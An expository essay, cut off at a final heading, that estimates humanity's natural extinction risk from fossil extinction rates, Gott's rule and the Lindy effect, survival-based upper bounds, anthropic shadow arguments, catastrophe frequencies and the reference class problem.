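Evidence on whether extinction risk depends on age is mixed for mammals, the group that includes humans. Among ruminants, the risk falls with age for species but not for genera. Among graptolites, young species were at greater risk when extinction rates were low, and old species were at greater risk during mass extinctions. Age made no difference when rates were high but short of a mass extinction.

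Kocáková and colleagues tested whether extinction risk depends on age in sharks and rays, using more than 20,000 fossil finds from the past 145 million years. They used the program PyRate to estimate how extinction rates had changed, and divided the period into ten intervals of constant, moderate or intense extinction. They trained a neural network on simulated fossil records, in which they knew how risk depended on age, and applied it to the real finds. Earlier methods had assumed that risk either rises or falls with age, but this one also allowed for high risk in both young and old species.

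Among sharks and rays, age affected extinction risk in all ten intervals. In five of them the risk simply fell with age, and in the other five that pattern occurred together with another. Across the whole record, the risk was highest at an age of half a million years. It was about a third of that level at 4.7 million years, a sixth at 13.9 million and a tenth at 49.5 million. Under Gott's rule, the hazard is one divided by the age, so it would fall 99-fold over the same range. The data therefore fit neither a constant hazard nor Gott's rule, because the risk fell with age but by much less than the rule predicts.

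In periods of intense extinction, the difference in extinction risk between species 4.7 million and 13.9 million years old nearly disappeared, so age protects a species less in disasters that kill many species at once.

The result depends partly on the method. In three intervals around the extinction of the dinosaurs, an older statistical technique applied to the same fossils showed extinction risk rising with age. Kocáková and colleagues attribute this to coarse dating, which makes short-lived species look longer-lived than they were. The neural network accounts for coarse dating, but the age of a typical fossil in their data is known only to within a range of 5 to 7 million years, so the network's estimate for species half a million years old relies heavily on the simulations. A simpler check supports their main finding. Older species were less likely to die out in 22 of 30 geological stages,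 and the trend was statistically significant in 12. No stage showed a significant trend the other way.

Young species may be vulnerable because they start with small populations and narrow ranges. In a model called neutral theory, individuals of every species have the same chances of dying and reproducing, so populations grow and shrink only by luck. Many new species vanish early because they begin with few members. The model closely fits the durations of well-dated Palaeozoic plankton. Age is informative in this model only because old species tend to have large populations. We already know that there are more than eight billion humans, so our species' age adds no information about this kind of risk.

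The history of a species' range may also be a better guide than its age. In many groups, a species' range expands to a single peak and then shrinks until the species dies out. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* suggests looking at where a species is in this cycle. By that measure, a young species whose range is shrinking is in more danger than an old one that is still spreading.

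### A constant hazard of unknown size

A species' age can help predict its remaining time even if every species has a constant extinction hazard, because we don't know how large the hazard is. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) analyses the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures.

An atom of an unknown radioactive isotope has the same chance of decaying each hour, but every hour it survives makes it more likely that the isotope is long-lived.

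Ord shows that this reasoning can lead to Gott's rule. Suppose the hazard k is equally likely to have any value from zero to some maximum K. For a known hazard, the chance of surviving to age t is e^(−kt). Averaged over all the possible hazards, it is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

Once Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is approximately 1/(Kt). The chance that something of age t lasts at least Yt longer is S((1 + Y)t) divided by S(t), which is then approximately 1/(1 + Y), matching Gott's rule. Removing the maximum makes the match exact. The chance of a total duration T is then proportional to 1/T², the prior that Caves found the rule requires when the age is known.

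Van Valen and Gott can therefore both be right. Each species may have a constant extinction hazard, so that its age does not affect its prospects, while an observer who knows nothing about that hazard should still expect an old species to outlast a young one. For this to hold at every age, the observer must consider hazards arbitrarily close to zero possible. If there is a known lowest hazard, the effect fades at great ages and the forecast approaches that of the constant-hazard model. This matters for Gott's longest forecasts, since no mammal species is known to have lasted close to 100 million years.

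Surviving longer can raise a species' expected remaining time even if its extinction hazard rises with age. Ord finds that this happens if the hazard grows in proportion to a power of age and we are equally uncertain about its scale, but not if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for adult humans. Evidence that North American mammals grew more vulnerable with age therefore doesn't by itself prove that age is uninformative.

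Ord also separates two versions of the effect that people often confuse. In one, the median remaining time equals the present age, as in Gott's rule. In the other, which goes back to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, the mean does, and the chance of reaching twice the present age is one in four. For a species 300,000 years old, this second version implies a risk of about 1 in 1,500 in the next century, twice the 1 in 3,000 that Gott's rule gives.

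The same mathematics applies to a mixture of species with different known hazards. Suppose half of a group has a hazard of 2 per million years and the other half 0.5, for an initial average of 1.25. The vulnerable half dies out faster, so the average among the survivors falls to 0.77 after one million years and 0.57 after two. Van Valen worked out that mixing two straight survivorship curves always gives one that flattens. But in simulations with equal numbers in both groups, the flattening was hard to detect unless the hazards differed by a factor of about three or more. A group can therefore have a roughly straight curve even if its species differ considerably in risk.

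Smits found that a mammal species' specialisation, ancestry and time of origin all affect how long it lasts. An old mammal species is therefore probably one of the hardier ones, but its age adds less information if we already know its diet and relatives.

### Combining the fossils with our age

Ord notes that one person's survival to a given age hardly changes our view of human mortality, because life tables already combine the deaths of millions of people. Similarly, the more we know from fossils about the range of extinction hazards, the less our own species' age should change our estimate of its extinction risk.

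We can calculate how much less. The usual way to describe uncertainty about a constant hazard is a gamma distribution, which has a shape α and a second parameter β, measured here in millions of years. The mean hazard is α/β, and a larger α means less uncertainty around that mean. Dorsch, in an article also called *The Lindy Effect*, gives the rule for updating it. If the species has survived for s million years, add s to β and leave α as it was. The chance of surviving another t million years is then

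((β + s)/(β + s + t))^α

Suppose fossils suggest a mean hazard of one extinction per million years, and take α = 1, so β is also 1. This distribution is wide, with a 10% chance that the hazard is below 0.105 per million years and a 10% chance that it is above 2.3. Before we consider the species' age, its risk of extinction in the next century is 0.0001/1.0001, or about 1 in 10,000. After 300,000 years, β rises to 1.3 and the risk becomes 0.0001/1.3001, or about 1 in 13,000.

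In this formula, the fossil evidence has the same effect as an extra million years of survival. Without it, β would start at zero, making all hazards equally likely, and the formula would reduce to Gott's rule, s/(s + t). Gott's rule gives a high near-term risk because its only evidence is our 300,000 years of survival. Adding even vague knowledge of other species lowers that risk by a factor of more than four.

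Other assumptions give the following results.

| Prior for the hazard | Age of species | Risk in next century, before age | Risk in next century, after age | Chance of another million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards equally likely (Gott's rule) | 300,000 years | None defined | 1 in 3,000 | 23% |
| Mean 1 per million years, α = 1 | 300,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 57% |
| Mean 1 per million years, α = 4 | 300,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,750 | 43% |
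| Mean 0.3 per million years, α = 1 | 300,000 years | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 36,000 | 78% |
| Mean 1 per million years, α = 1 | 2 million years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 75% |

With α = 4 we are more confident about the hazard, so 300,000 years of survival changes the risk by only about 7%. The last row measures our age from the origin of the genus *Homo*. Survival since then changes the risk far more, because that period is twice as long as the average duration that the prior assumes. That calculation needs a prior for whole lineages rather than named species.

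If mammals resembled sharks and rays, a young species would face a higher extinction risk than average. A species half a million years old would be about three times as vulnerable as one several million years old, which could raise the fossil estimate for mammals from about 1 in 30,000 per century to about 1 in 10,000. That adjustment is uncertain because shark species last about 18 million years on average, far longer than mammal species, and nobody knows whether vulnerability falls over a fixed number of years or over a fixed share of a species' typical lifetime.

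The choice of comparison group affects the estimated risk more than our age does. The mean extinction hazard is about 1 per million years for extinct hominins and about 0.3 for mammals in general. For a species of our age, switching from the hominin figure to the mammal figure cuts the risk per century by almost two thirds, from 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 36,000. Taking account of the 300,000 years we have already survived cuts it by less than a quarter with either figure.

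## What humanity's survival so far shows

Any estimate of humanity's extinction hazard from its age needs a prior, and people disagree about which to use. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating how high the natural hazard could be before our survival to date becomes too improbable to believe, rather than estimating its actual level. This upper limit covers all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of, which a list of known hazards would miss.

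### Ruling out high rates

With a constant hazard μ, the chance that a species survives for t years is e^(−μt). When we know the survival time but not the hazard, the same expression is called the likelihood of μ, and it measures how well each possible hazard accounts for the survival. If humanity is 200,000 years old, its chance of lasting this long was e^(−0.2), or 82%, at a hazard of 1 in 1 million per year. At 1 in 100,000 it was e^(−2), or 13.5%. At 1 in 10,000 it was e^(−20), about 1 in 485 million, so humanity would have needed extraordinary luck to survive this long.

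Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare every rate with a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, at which survival was almost certain. The relative likelihood L of a rate is therefore practically e^(−μt). Solving for μ gives the rate at which the relative likelihood falls to L:

μ = ln(1/L)/t

The upper limit on the annual extinction rate is ln(1/L) divided by 200,000 years, where L is the chance of surviving that long at that rate. If L is 1 in 10, the limit is 1 in 87,000 per year. If L is one in a million, it is 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are modestly confident that the true rate is below the first limit and nearly certain that it is below the second. For the same L, a longer survival record gives a lower limit.

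| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual limit, L = 1 in 10 | Annual limit, L = 1 in 100 | Annual limit, L = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 434,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

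An extinction risk of at most 1 in 87,000 per year comes to at most about 1 in 870 per century. Gott's estimate of 1 in 2,000 per century and the mammal fossil estimates of 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 40,000 are both well below that limit. Humanity would have had a 37% chance of surviving 200,000 years at Gott's rate and over 90% at the mammal rates, a difference too small to decide between them.

The limit from two million years of *Homo* is weaker than it looks, because *Homo* had several branches and only one of them had to last. If species branch as often as they die out, the chance that a genus survives for t years is 1/(1 + μt), where μ is the yearly extinction rate of each species. The chance for a single species is e^(−μt). Setting the chance for the genus to 1 in 10 gives an upper limit on μ of 1 in 222,000 per year, instead of the 1 in 870,000 given by the single-species formula. Setting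 it to one in a million gives no useful limit, because μ could then be as high as 1 in 2 per year. The shorter records of *Homo sapiens* avoid this problem.

### Relative likelihoods and probabilities

A relative likelihood of 1 in 10 for a hazard of 1 in 87,000 means that our survival was a tenth as probable at that hazard as at one close to zero. It doesn't mean that there is a 10% probability of a hazard above 1 in 87,000, because calculating that probability requires a prior.

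Someone who was 90% sure, before considering our survival, that the hazard is 1 in 87,000 per year, and otherwise thought it was close to zero, would still be 47% sure after considering it, because the survival record cuts the odds from 9 to 1 to 0.9 to 1. If the suspected hazard were 1 in 14,000 instead, the same record would cut the odds by a factor of a million, and the probability would fall from 90% to about 1 in 110,000. Few people hold an opinion strong enough to withstand that, so we can be nearly certain that the hazard is below 1 in 14,000 per year, but not that it is below 1 in 87,000.

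Under the prior behind Gott's rule, which makes all hazards equally likely, the probability that the hazard exceeds 1 in 87,000 per year is 10%, the same as the chance of surviving 200,000 years at that hazard. The fossil-based prior, with a mean of one extinction per million years and α = 1, counts as an extra million years of survival. The total of 1.2 million years is six times 200,000, so the probability falls from one-tenth to one-tenth to the sixth power, or one in a million.

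### How long observers take to arise

Nobody could have done this calculation 190,000 years ago, because it requires writing and science. If a species needs a long time to develop those, every species that examines its own record will find a long one, however dangerous its past was. Some of our 200,000 years of survival might therefore provide no evidence about the hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues credit this objection partly to a 2018 critique of natural pandemic estimates by David Manheim.

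To measure the effect, they calculate the chance that humanity outlasts time t, given that it survives long enough to produce observers, meaning people able to collect reliable data on their own species' survival. The answer depends on how long observers take to arise, so they try four models:

- Observers arise in a single step that has the same chance of happening every year, as if language came from one lucky mutation.
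- There is a single step, but its chance rises with time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Several steps have to happen in order, such as the development of tools, culture and language.
- Observers arise after a fixed time, with no element of chance.

In the first model, let θ be the annual chance of the step. The likelihood of μ becomes

((θ + μ)/θ) e^(−μt) − (μ/θ) e^(−(μ+θ)t)

When observers arise quickly, θ is large and this expression is close to e^(−μt). As θ shrinks towards zero, it approaches (1 + μt) e^(−μt), so the correction is at most a factor of 1 + μt. That factor is large for high rates, but e^(−μt) falls so steeply as μ rises that a small increase in μ offsets it.

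| Average wait for observers | Annual limit, L = 1 in 10 | Annual limit, L = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 13,600 |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 12,300 |
| Billions of years | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

(These limits come from the formula. The published table gives nearly the same limits but lists them beside values of θ that don't match the waiting times.) Even in the worst case, the limit rises by a factor of only 1.7 at a relative likelihood of 1 in 10, and 1.2 at 1 in a million.

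The bias stays small because species in a dangerous world have little time to produce observers. Suppose the average species dies out after 1,000 years, while observers take a million years on average to arise. Almost every species dies out before observers arise, and the few that do produce them take about 1,000 years on average, so their observers look back on a short record. A record of 200,000 years would be extremely unlikely. Requiring a second step before observers arise only doubles the typical record, to about 2,000 years.

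The bias becomes severe when early observers are nearly impossible. With a fixed waiting time τ before observers appear, the likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after τ count. If observers always take 195,000 years to appear, a record of 200,000 years contains only 5,000 years of evidence, and the limit at a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200 per year. The second and third models behave almost like this fixed wait when the chance of observers rises very steeply or the sequence has many steps. But for our record to be typical at the highest hazard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude, the sequence needs more than a dozen steps, which puts the chance of observers within the first 10,000 years below one in a trillion.

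They find such confidence about timing unrealistic. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the odds against a lineage lasting 200,000 years are hundreds of millions to one. Anyone who accepts that a lineage could be that lucky has little reason to rule out a species developing science unusually fast. As evidence that the timing could vary, they note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This shows that populations can reach the same stage of development more than 100,000 years apart. It is weaker evidence about the timing of science, since no human population could date a fossil until very recently.

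### The anthropic shadow

Selection could also distort the record of past disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could have prevented our existence, because only planets that escaped them have anyone to count them. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some past period and Q the chance that our ancestors would have survived it. Given that we exist, the chance that it is in our past is

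PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

"Anthropic Shadow" uses the example of an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Indonesian supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago. It sets the probability of the eruption at P = 0.5 and the probability that observers survive it at Q = 0.1. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have the eruption, and observers survive on 50 of those. The other 500 planets have no eruption and keep their observers. So 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, while the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and observers never find a catastrophe that nobody survives in their own past.

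Selection can also guarantee that we find a disaster in our past, if humans could not have emerged without it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which contains an earlier version of the model, discusses the asteroid that struck at the end of the age of dinosaurs. Only an object within a certain range of sizes could have led to the emergence of humans.

Ćirković and colleagues expect the anthropic shadow to affect estimates for hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors, that occur at an uncertain rate, and that we know about mainly from evidence on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description best. Astronomers can now estimate the risk from asteroids by surveying objects whose orbits come near Earth, and the risk from exploding stars by looking at other galaxies. The Moon keeps its craters far longer than Earth does, but researchers can't yet date enough of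 them, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

The argument is strongest against a defence of particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that accelerators could not trigger a collapse of the vacuum, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without causing one. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed any other outcome. Max Tegmark and Bostrom instead estimated the risk from the date of Earth's formation. If such collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a collapse reached them. Because Earth formed fairly late, they infer a rate below one per billion years.

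### Whether survival is itself evidence

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the reasoning with an imaginary planet where catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky from blue to green for good. After a million years the sky is still blue. The inhabitants can ignore its colour when they estimate how often catastrophes happen, because two corrections cancel out. Planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average, which is a reason to raise the estimate, but a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, which is a reason to lower it by exactly the same amount.

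Survival cancels out in the same way. Suppose we think the chance of an eruption in some period is equally likely to be 50% or 5%, and that one planet in ten survives an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets with the higher risk, 500 have no eruption and 50 survive one. Out of 1,000 with the lower risk, 950 have no eruption and 5 survive one. If we find no eruption in our own record, we are on one of the 1,450 planets with a clean record, of which 500, or 34%, have the higher risk. Comparing the 50% and 95% chances of a clean record, without considering survival, also gives 34%.

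The shadow argument gives 48%. It assumes that observers exist whichever kind of planet is real, then compares how often they find a clean record, which is 500 times in 550 on the dangerous planets and 950 in 955 on the safer ones. The shadow therefore appears only if our existence is no evidence of how safe the planet is.

One defence of that assumption is that our existence should never surprise us, because we could never have observed our own absence. The essay responds with an example of two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If your survival were no evidence about which gun you held, you would have no reason to keep it for a second round. But before the first round, your chance of surviving both is about 50% if you plan to keep the same gun, compared with about 1 in 1,000 if you plan to switch.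 A commenter replies that the blue-sky planet is the wrong comparison, because its people could have lived to see a green sky, whereas we could not have lived to see our own extinction.

Another defence of the anthropic shadow is that the universe may contain so many inhabited planets that people like us would exist somewhere however high the hazard. This restores the shadow only if the reference class contains only observers living at the same point in their planet's history as we do. If the class includes all observers at all times, people as late as us are rarer where catastrophes are common, so our survival is again evidence of a lower hazard. The doomsday argument still separately shifts the estimate towards an early end, but Olum's rule, which favours hypotheses with more observers, removes that shift too.

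*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a LessWrong essay, supposes that the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, with both equally likely at the start. It then updates on humanity's survival using two rival rules, one that treats you as a random observer within whichever universe exists and Olum's rule. Both give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. They agree because, in this example, every universe in which someone lives after the Cold War has the same population. The essay assumes a single inhabited world, so it doesn't answer the defence based on many planets.

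This dispute also affects the limits from humanity's age. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept the critics' starting point and treat the existence of observers as given. In the fixed-time model, the likelihood is then e^(−μ(t − τ)). If our existence counts as evidence, we must multiply this by the chance of lasting until observers arose, e^(−μτ), which gives the original likelihood, e^(−μt). The limits therefore fail badly only if observers take a nearly fixed time to arise and our having lasted that long is no evidence of a low hazard. There are reasons to doubt both conditions, though the second is still disputed.

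### The frequency of natural catastrophes

A limit on the total natural hazard must also fit what geologists and astronomers know about particular hazards. The limit would be wrong if disasters capable of killing everyone struck more often than it allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected these estimates of the average interval between events.

| Event | Average interval (years) | Chance per century |
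|---|---|---|
| Eruption of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 or 1.1 million | 1 in 170 or 1 in 11,000 |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
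| Vacuum collapse | More than 1 billion | Less than 1 in 10 million |

Without the smaller eruptions and asteroids, these rates add up to about one event in 4.7 million years. Even if every event killed everyone, the risk would be about 1 in 47,000 per century, which is below every limit estimated from humanity's age. Most of this risk comes from asteroids at least 5 km across. Some researchers estimate that impacts that would seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only once in 15 million years, which would roughly halve the total.

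The extinction risk from volcanoes is harder to bound because the two estimates of how often large eruptions occur differ by a factor of 65. If they occur every 17,000 years, humanity has lived through about twelve. If each had been certain to kill everyone, the annual hazard would be 1 in 17,000, which is above the limit of 1 in 87,000, so each eruption can have had at most about a one-in-five chance of causing extinction. If they occur every 1.1 million years, our species has probably met none, and its survival is almost no evidence of how deadly they are.

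The Toba eruption is the best test of whether humanity survived by luck. Ćirković and colleagues cite the theory that it cut humanity to about 1,000 people, but later evidence counts against humanity having come that close to extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite sediments from Lake Malawi that show no volcanic winter in East Africa, and traces of people in South Africa who thrived before and after the eruption. The sediments average over decades, so they can't rule out a short, severe disaster. The genetic evidence is stronger. Among the other great apes, only eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may have shrunk to small populations at about that time. The fate of the other apes didn't affect whether humans would be here to study it, so observer selection can't explain why most of them survived unharmed. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, volcanologists doubt that any single eruption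 could cause human extinction.

The rate of mass extinctions provides a check on extinction risk that doesn't require a list of causes. Five major and 13 lesser mass extinctions have occurred in the past 541 million years, an average of one every 30 million years. If each would have killed all humans, the risk would be 1 in 300,000 per century, about a tenth of the risk implied by ordinary mammal extinction rates. Most fossil mammal species must therefore have died out between mass extinctions.

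For some hazards, observations give a better risk estimate than the long-run average. Astronomers have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than 1 km across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that this puts the chance of an impact in the next century at 1 in 120,000, 24 times lower than the average frequency implies. *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026) suggests that the current risk from supernovae is also low. It simulates galaxies and averages the rate of extinction-level events over all habitable planets. For the past five or six billion years, the most likely cosmic cause has been a close encounter with another star, at no more than about 1 in 10,000 per billion years. Supernovae were the main danger in the early universe, when stars formed much faster. Because the average covers many kinds of galaxy, it doesn't replace an estimate for the Sun's surroundings, but it doesn't depend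 on Earth's record, so the anthropic shadow can't affect it.

### Natural hazards in a modern world

The limits apply only to hazards that have stayed the same or declined. A recent rise would hardly show in the record. If the hazard had been close to zero for 199,900 years and then 1 in 1,000 per year for the last century, humanity's chance of surviving to the present would still be 90%.

Natural disease is the clearest example of a hazard that may have risen. An infection that once died out with an isolated band can now cross the world by air, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues again cite Manheim on this point. The old limit can still be used to calculate how much conditions would have to have changed to support a higher estimate. Someone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 per year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times worse, using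 the limit of 1 in 14,000, or at least 870 times worse, using the limit from two million years of *Homo*. If any hazard is over twice the natural limit, more than half of it must come from what people have changed.

Expert guesses about pandemics are much lower than that. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 0.05% for extinction by a natural pandemic before 2100, against 2% for an engineered one. The estimate for natural pandemics is about 1 in 184,000 per year, which fits the limit from 200,000 years of survival but is almost five times the limit from two million years. Anyone who accepts the longer record must therefore attribute most of the 0.05% to modern conditions or think it too high. The estimate nearly fits the weaker limit that allows for branching. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*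 gives Ord's estimate for natural pandemics as 0.01% per century, which is just below even the strictest limit, although it covers permanent ruin as well as extinction.

History gives little reason to expect disease to wipe out a species as widespread as ours. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infection contributed to 3.7% of the species extinctions known from 1500 to 2008, and knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. But diseases brought by Europeans killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, who had no previous exposure to them.

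Baum thinks the deep past is a poor guide to natural risk today, and ranks pandemics, asteroids and space weather as the natural hazards most likely to prove large. Space weather, meaning storms of particles and radiation from the Sun, posed little danger to people without electricity. A severe storm could now cut the power on which food and water supplies depend, so the risk can grow even if the Sun's behaviour stays the same. Humanity's survival so far limits the chance that such a storm would kill everyone directly, but not the chance that the failures afterwards would bring down a civilisation.

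## Which reference class humans belong to

Humans can be classed as mammals, as hominins, or as a species 200,000 to 300,000 years old. Estimates based on fossil mammals, extinct hominins and Gott's rule, which considers only age, give different risks of human extinction in the next century. The estimates themselves don't show which class to use.

The reference class problem, which John Venn described in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), arises because any individual has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. An outcome that is common in one class may be rare in another. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin 2010) gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. Polling more people in both groups would give a more exact percentage of pacifists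 in each, but it wouldn't tell us which percentage to apply to Nixon.

Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher who named the reference class problem, held that a probability is a frequency in a long series of cases. On that view a single case has no probability of its own, so critics treated the problem as a flaw in the frequency theory. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival theories either have their own versions of the problem or give no guidance on what to expect. Hájek also separates the question of what the probability of human extinction really is from the question of which probability to rely on when we have to act. The first has no single answer, because every probability is relative to some condition, so the risk to humans as mammals and the risk to humans as hominins are correct answers to different questions. Hájek concedes that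 the second question remains a problem.

### The risk in each class

A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so dividing a rate in E/MSY by 10,000 gives the risk per century. The table shows the results for the mammal rates, hominins and generalist mammals, with Gott's rule for comparison.

| Class | E/MSY | Calculation | Chance of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything 200,000 years old (Gott's rule) | 5 | 100/200,100 | 1 in 2,000 |
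| Mammals, highest fossil rate | 1.8 | 1.8/10,000 = 0.00018 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Hominins | 0.95 | 0.95/10,000 = 0.000095 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Mammals, middle fossil rate | 0.4 | 0.4/10,000 = 0.00004 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Generalist mammals (fossil dogs) | 0.18 | 0.18/10,000 = 0.000018 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Mammals, rate from DNA | 0.023 | 0.023/10,000 = 0.0000023 | 1 in 435,000 |

The hominin rate comes from van Holstein and Foley's estimates of when each species lived. In their model where the chance of preservation varies over time, 17 species lived for a combined 16.8 million years. All but ours died out, which gives 16 extinctions, or 0.95 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY).

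The row for generalists uses extinct North American dogs with an intermediate diet of meat and other food as a stand-in. Balisi and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of these species lasted longer than 9 million years. If the hazard μ is constant, e^(−9μ) = 0.2, so μ is 0.18 per million years. Their estimates for other percentiles give values between 0.15 and 0.22. One of these dogs, *Cormocyon copei*, lasted 13 million years. The stand-in is imperfect because none of the dogs lived worldwide and the dog family as a whole has almost the same rate, 0.19.

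Three rows of the table describe mammals, and the eightyfold gap between the highest and lowest of them comes from how researchers measured the rates, not from the choice of reference class. Without the two extreme mammal rates, the risk varies about fivefold between fossil groups, from 1 in 10,500 for hominins to 1 in 56,000 for generalists. Gott's rule gives a risk five times the hominin rate.

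### The narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". This works well for life insurers, who have many deaths to count even among people of the same age and sex.

Franklin adds that a class should be narrowed only by relevant properties. A property is relevant if the outcome differs, on average, between cases with it and cases without it. The number of bathrooms is relevant to the price of a house, but the street number is not. An American court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian smuggler, had carried on seven earlier trips. The estimate used the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same New York airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a bridge toll collector, but there was no reason to think that toll collectors carry unusual amounts of heroin, so the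 class did not need to be narrowed to them.

Narrowing the reference class from mammals to hominins to *Homo* limits it to species more closely related to us, but leaves fewer extinctions to count. If the 16 hominin extinctions happened independently, chance alone leaves the true rate uncertain between about 0.55 and 1.55 E/MSY, a risk per century between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 6,500. The genus *Homo* had six extinctions in 7.7 million species-years, a rate of 0.78 E/MSY, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.29 to 1.7, a risk per century between 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 5,900.

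The range for *Homo* includes 0.4, the middle rate for fossil mammals, so six extinctions are too few to show whether *Homo* died out faster than other mammals. Hominins as a whole do seem to have died out faster, provided that anthropologists haven't divided them into too many species. Under Reichenbach's rule, we therefore stop narrowing the class somewhere between hominins and *Homo*, depending on how much uncertainty "reliable" allows, which the rule doesn't specify. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe the same difficulty with an insurance customer called Alice. Nobody in the records is identical to her, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and the death rate depends on which people it includes.

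Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argues that precise data for a broad class can often support a precise estimate for a narrower class whose own data are vague. On this approach, we could use the mammal extinction rate for *Homo* until evidence showed that *Homo* was different.

Van Holstein and Foley found that extinction slowed when there were more species in *Homo*, an unusual pattern that no other hominins showed. This suggests that species of *Homo* died out for unusual reasons, but not that their long-run extinction rate differed from the mammal average.

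### Species like us in the ways that matter

Another approach chooses the class by what causes the outcome. Roth and Tolbert describe a Black historian at a Washington club where most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were. A white woman handed the historian her coat check and demanded her coat. Race was a statistical clue to who worked there, but every attendant wore a uniform and the historian did not, so the proportion of attendants who were Black was irrelevant once she had looked at the clothes.

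Diet and habitat are the obvious traits to use when choosing a reference class of species. *Are specialists at risk under environmental change* reviews ten studies of diet and finds that specialists survived less well in eight of them. Mammals that lived in more kinds of environment also survived better. Humans eat almost anything and live almost everywhere, so by this standard our risk should be below the mammal average.

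Humans' large body size, by contrast, suggests a higher risk of extinction. *Higher origination and extinction rates in larger mammals* (2008) reports that large mammals die out faster than small ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that long generations are sometimes associated with a higher risk, and human generations are very long. Humans therefore belong to one class that raises the estimate and another that lowers it.

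According to Franklin, the ideal class contains only cases that share all the relevant properties. For humans, that would mean large, slow-breeding, widespread mammals with a varied diet, and there have been few of those. Data on the dog family also cast doubt on how much diet and size matter. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, a later study by the same team, found no significant link between these traits and the rates at which species arose and died out over the family's whole history. The method may have missed a real effect because it is designed to detect a steady rise or fall in risk, while extreme meat-eaters and extreme plant-eaters may both die out sooner than species in between.

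Which traits matter also depends on what is killing species. According to Quartz's *Do humans stand a chance in Earth's sixth mass extinction*, an article by palaeontologists, a wide geographic range protects species in normal times but made no difference to land vertebrates at the end of the Triassic, 201 million years ago. Few animals larger than a dog survived the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs. "Widespread generalist" may be a good reference class for humans in an ordinary century, but "animal larger than a dog" would be better after a large asteroid impact.

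Extinctions can also be left out of a reference class because of their cause. In van Holstein and Foley's dates, four of the six extinctions in *Homo* fall within the past 100,000 years, when *Homo sapiens* was spreading. If our species displaced the others, their extinctions are no guide to our own risk. Before that time, *Homo* had two extinctions in 7.3 million species-years, a rate of 0.27 per million species-years and a risk of about 1 in 36,500 per century. This is close to the usual estimates for mammals, but two extinctions are too few to show that *Homo* was an ordinary mammal genus until we arrived, because they are compatible with any rate from 0.03 to 1. Nobody knows whether our ancestors caused the other four.

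### Everything we know

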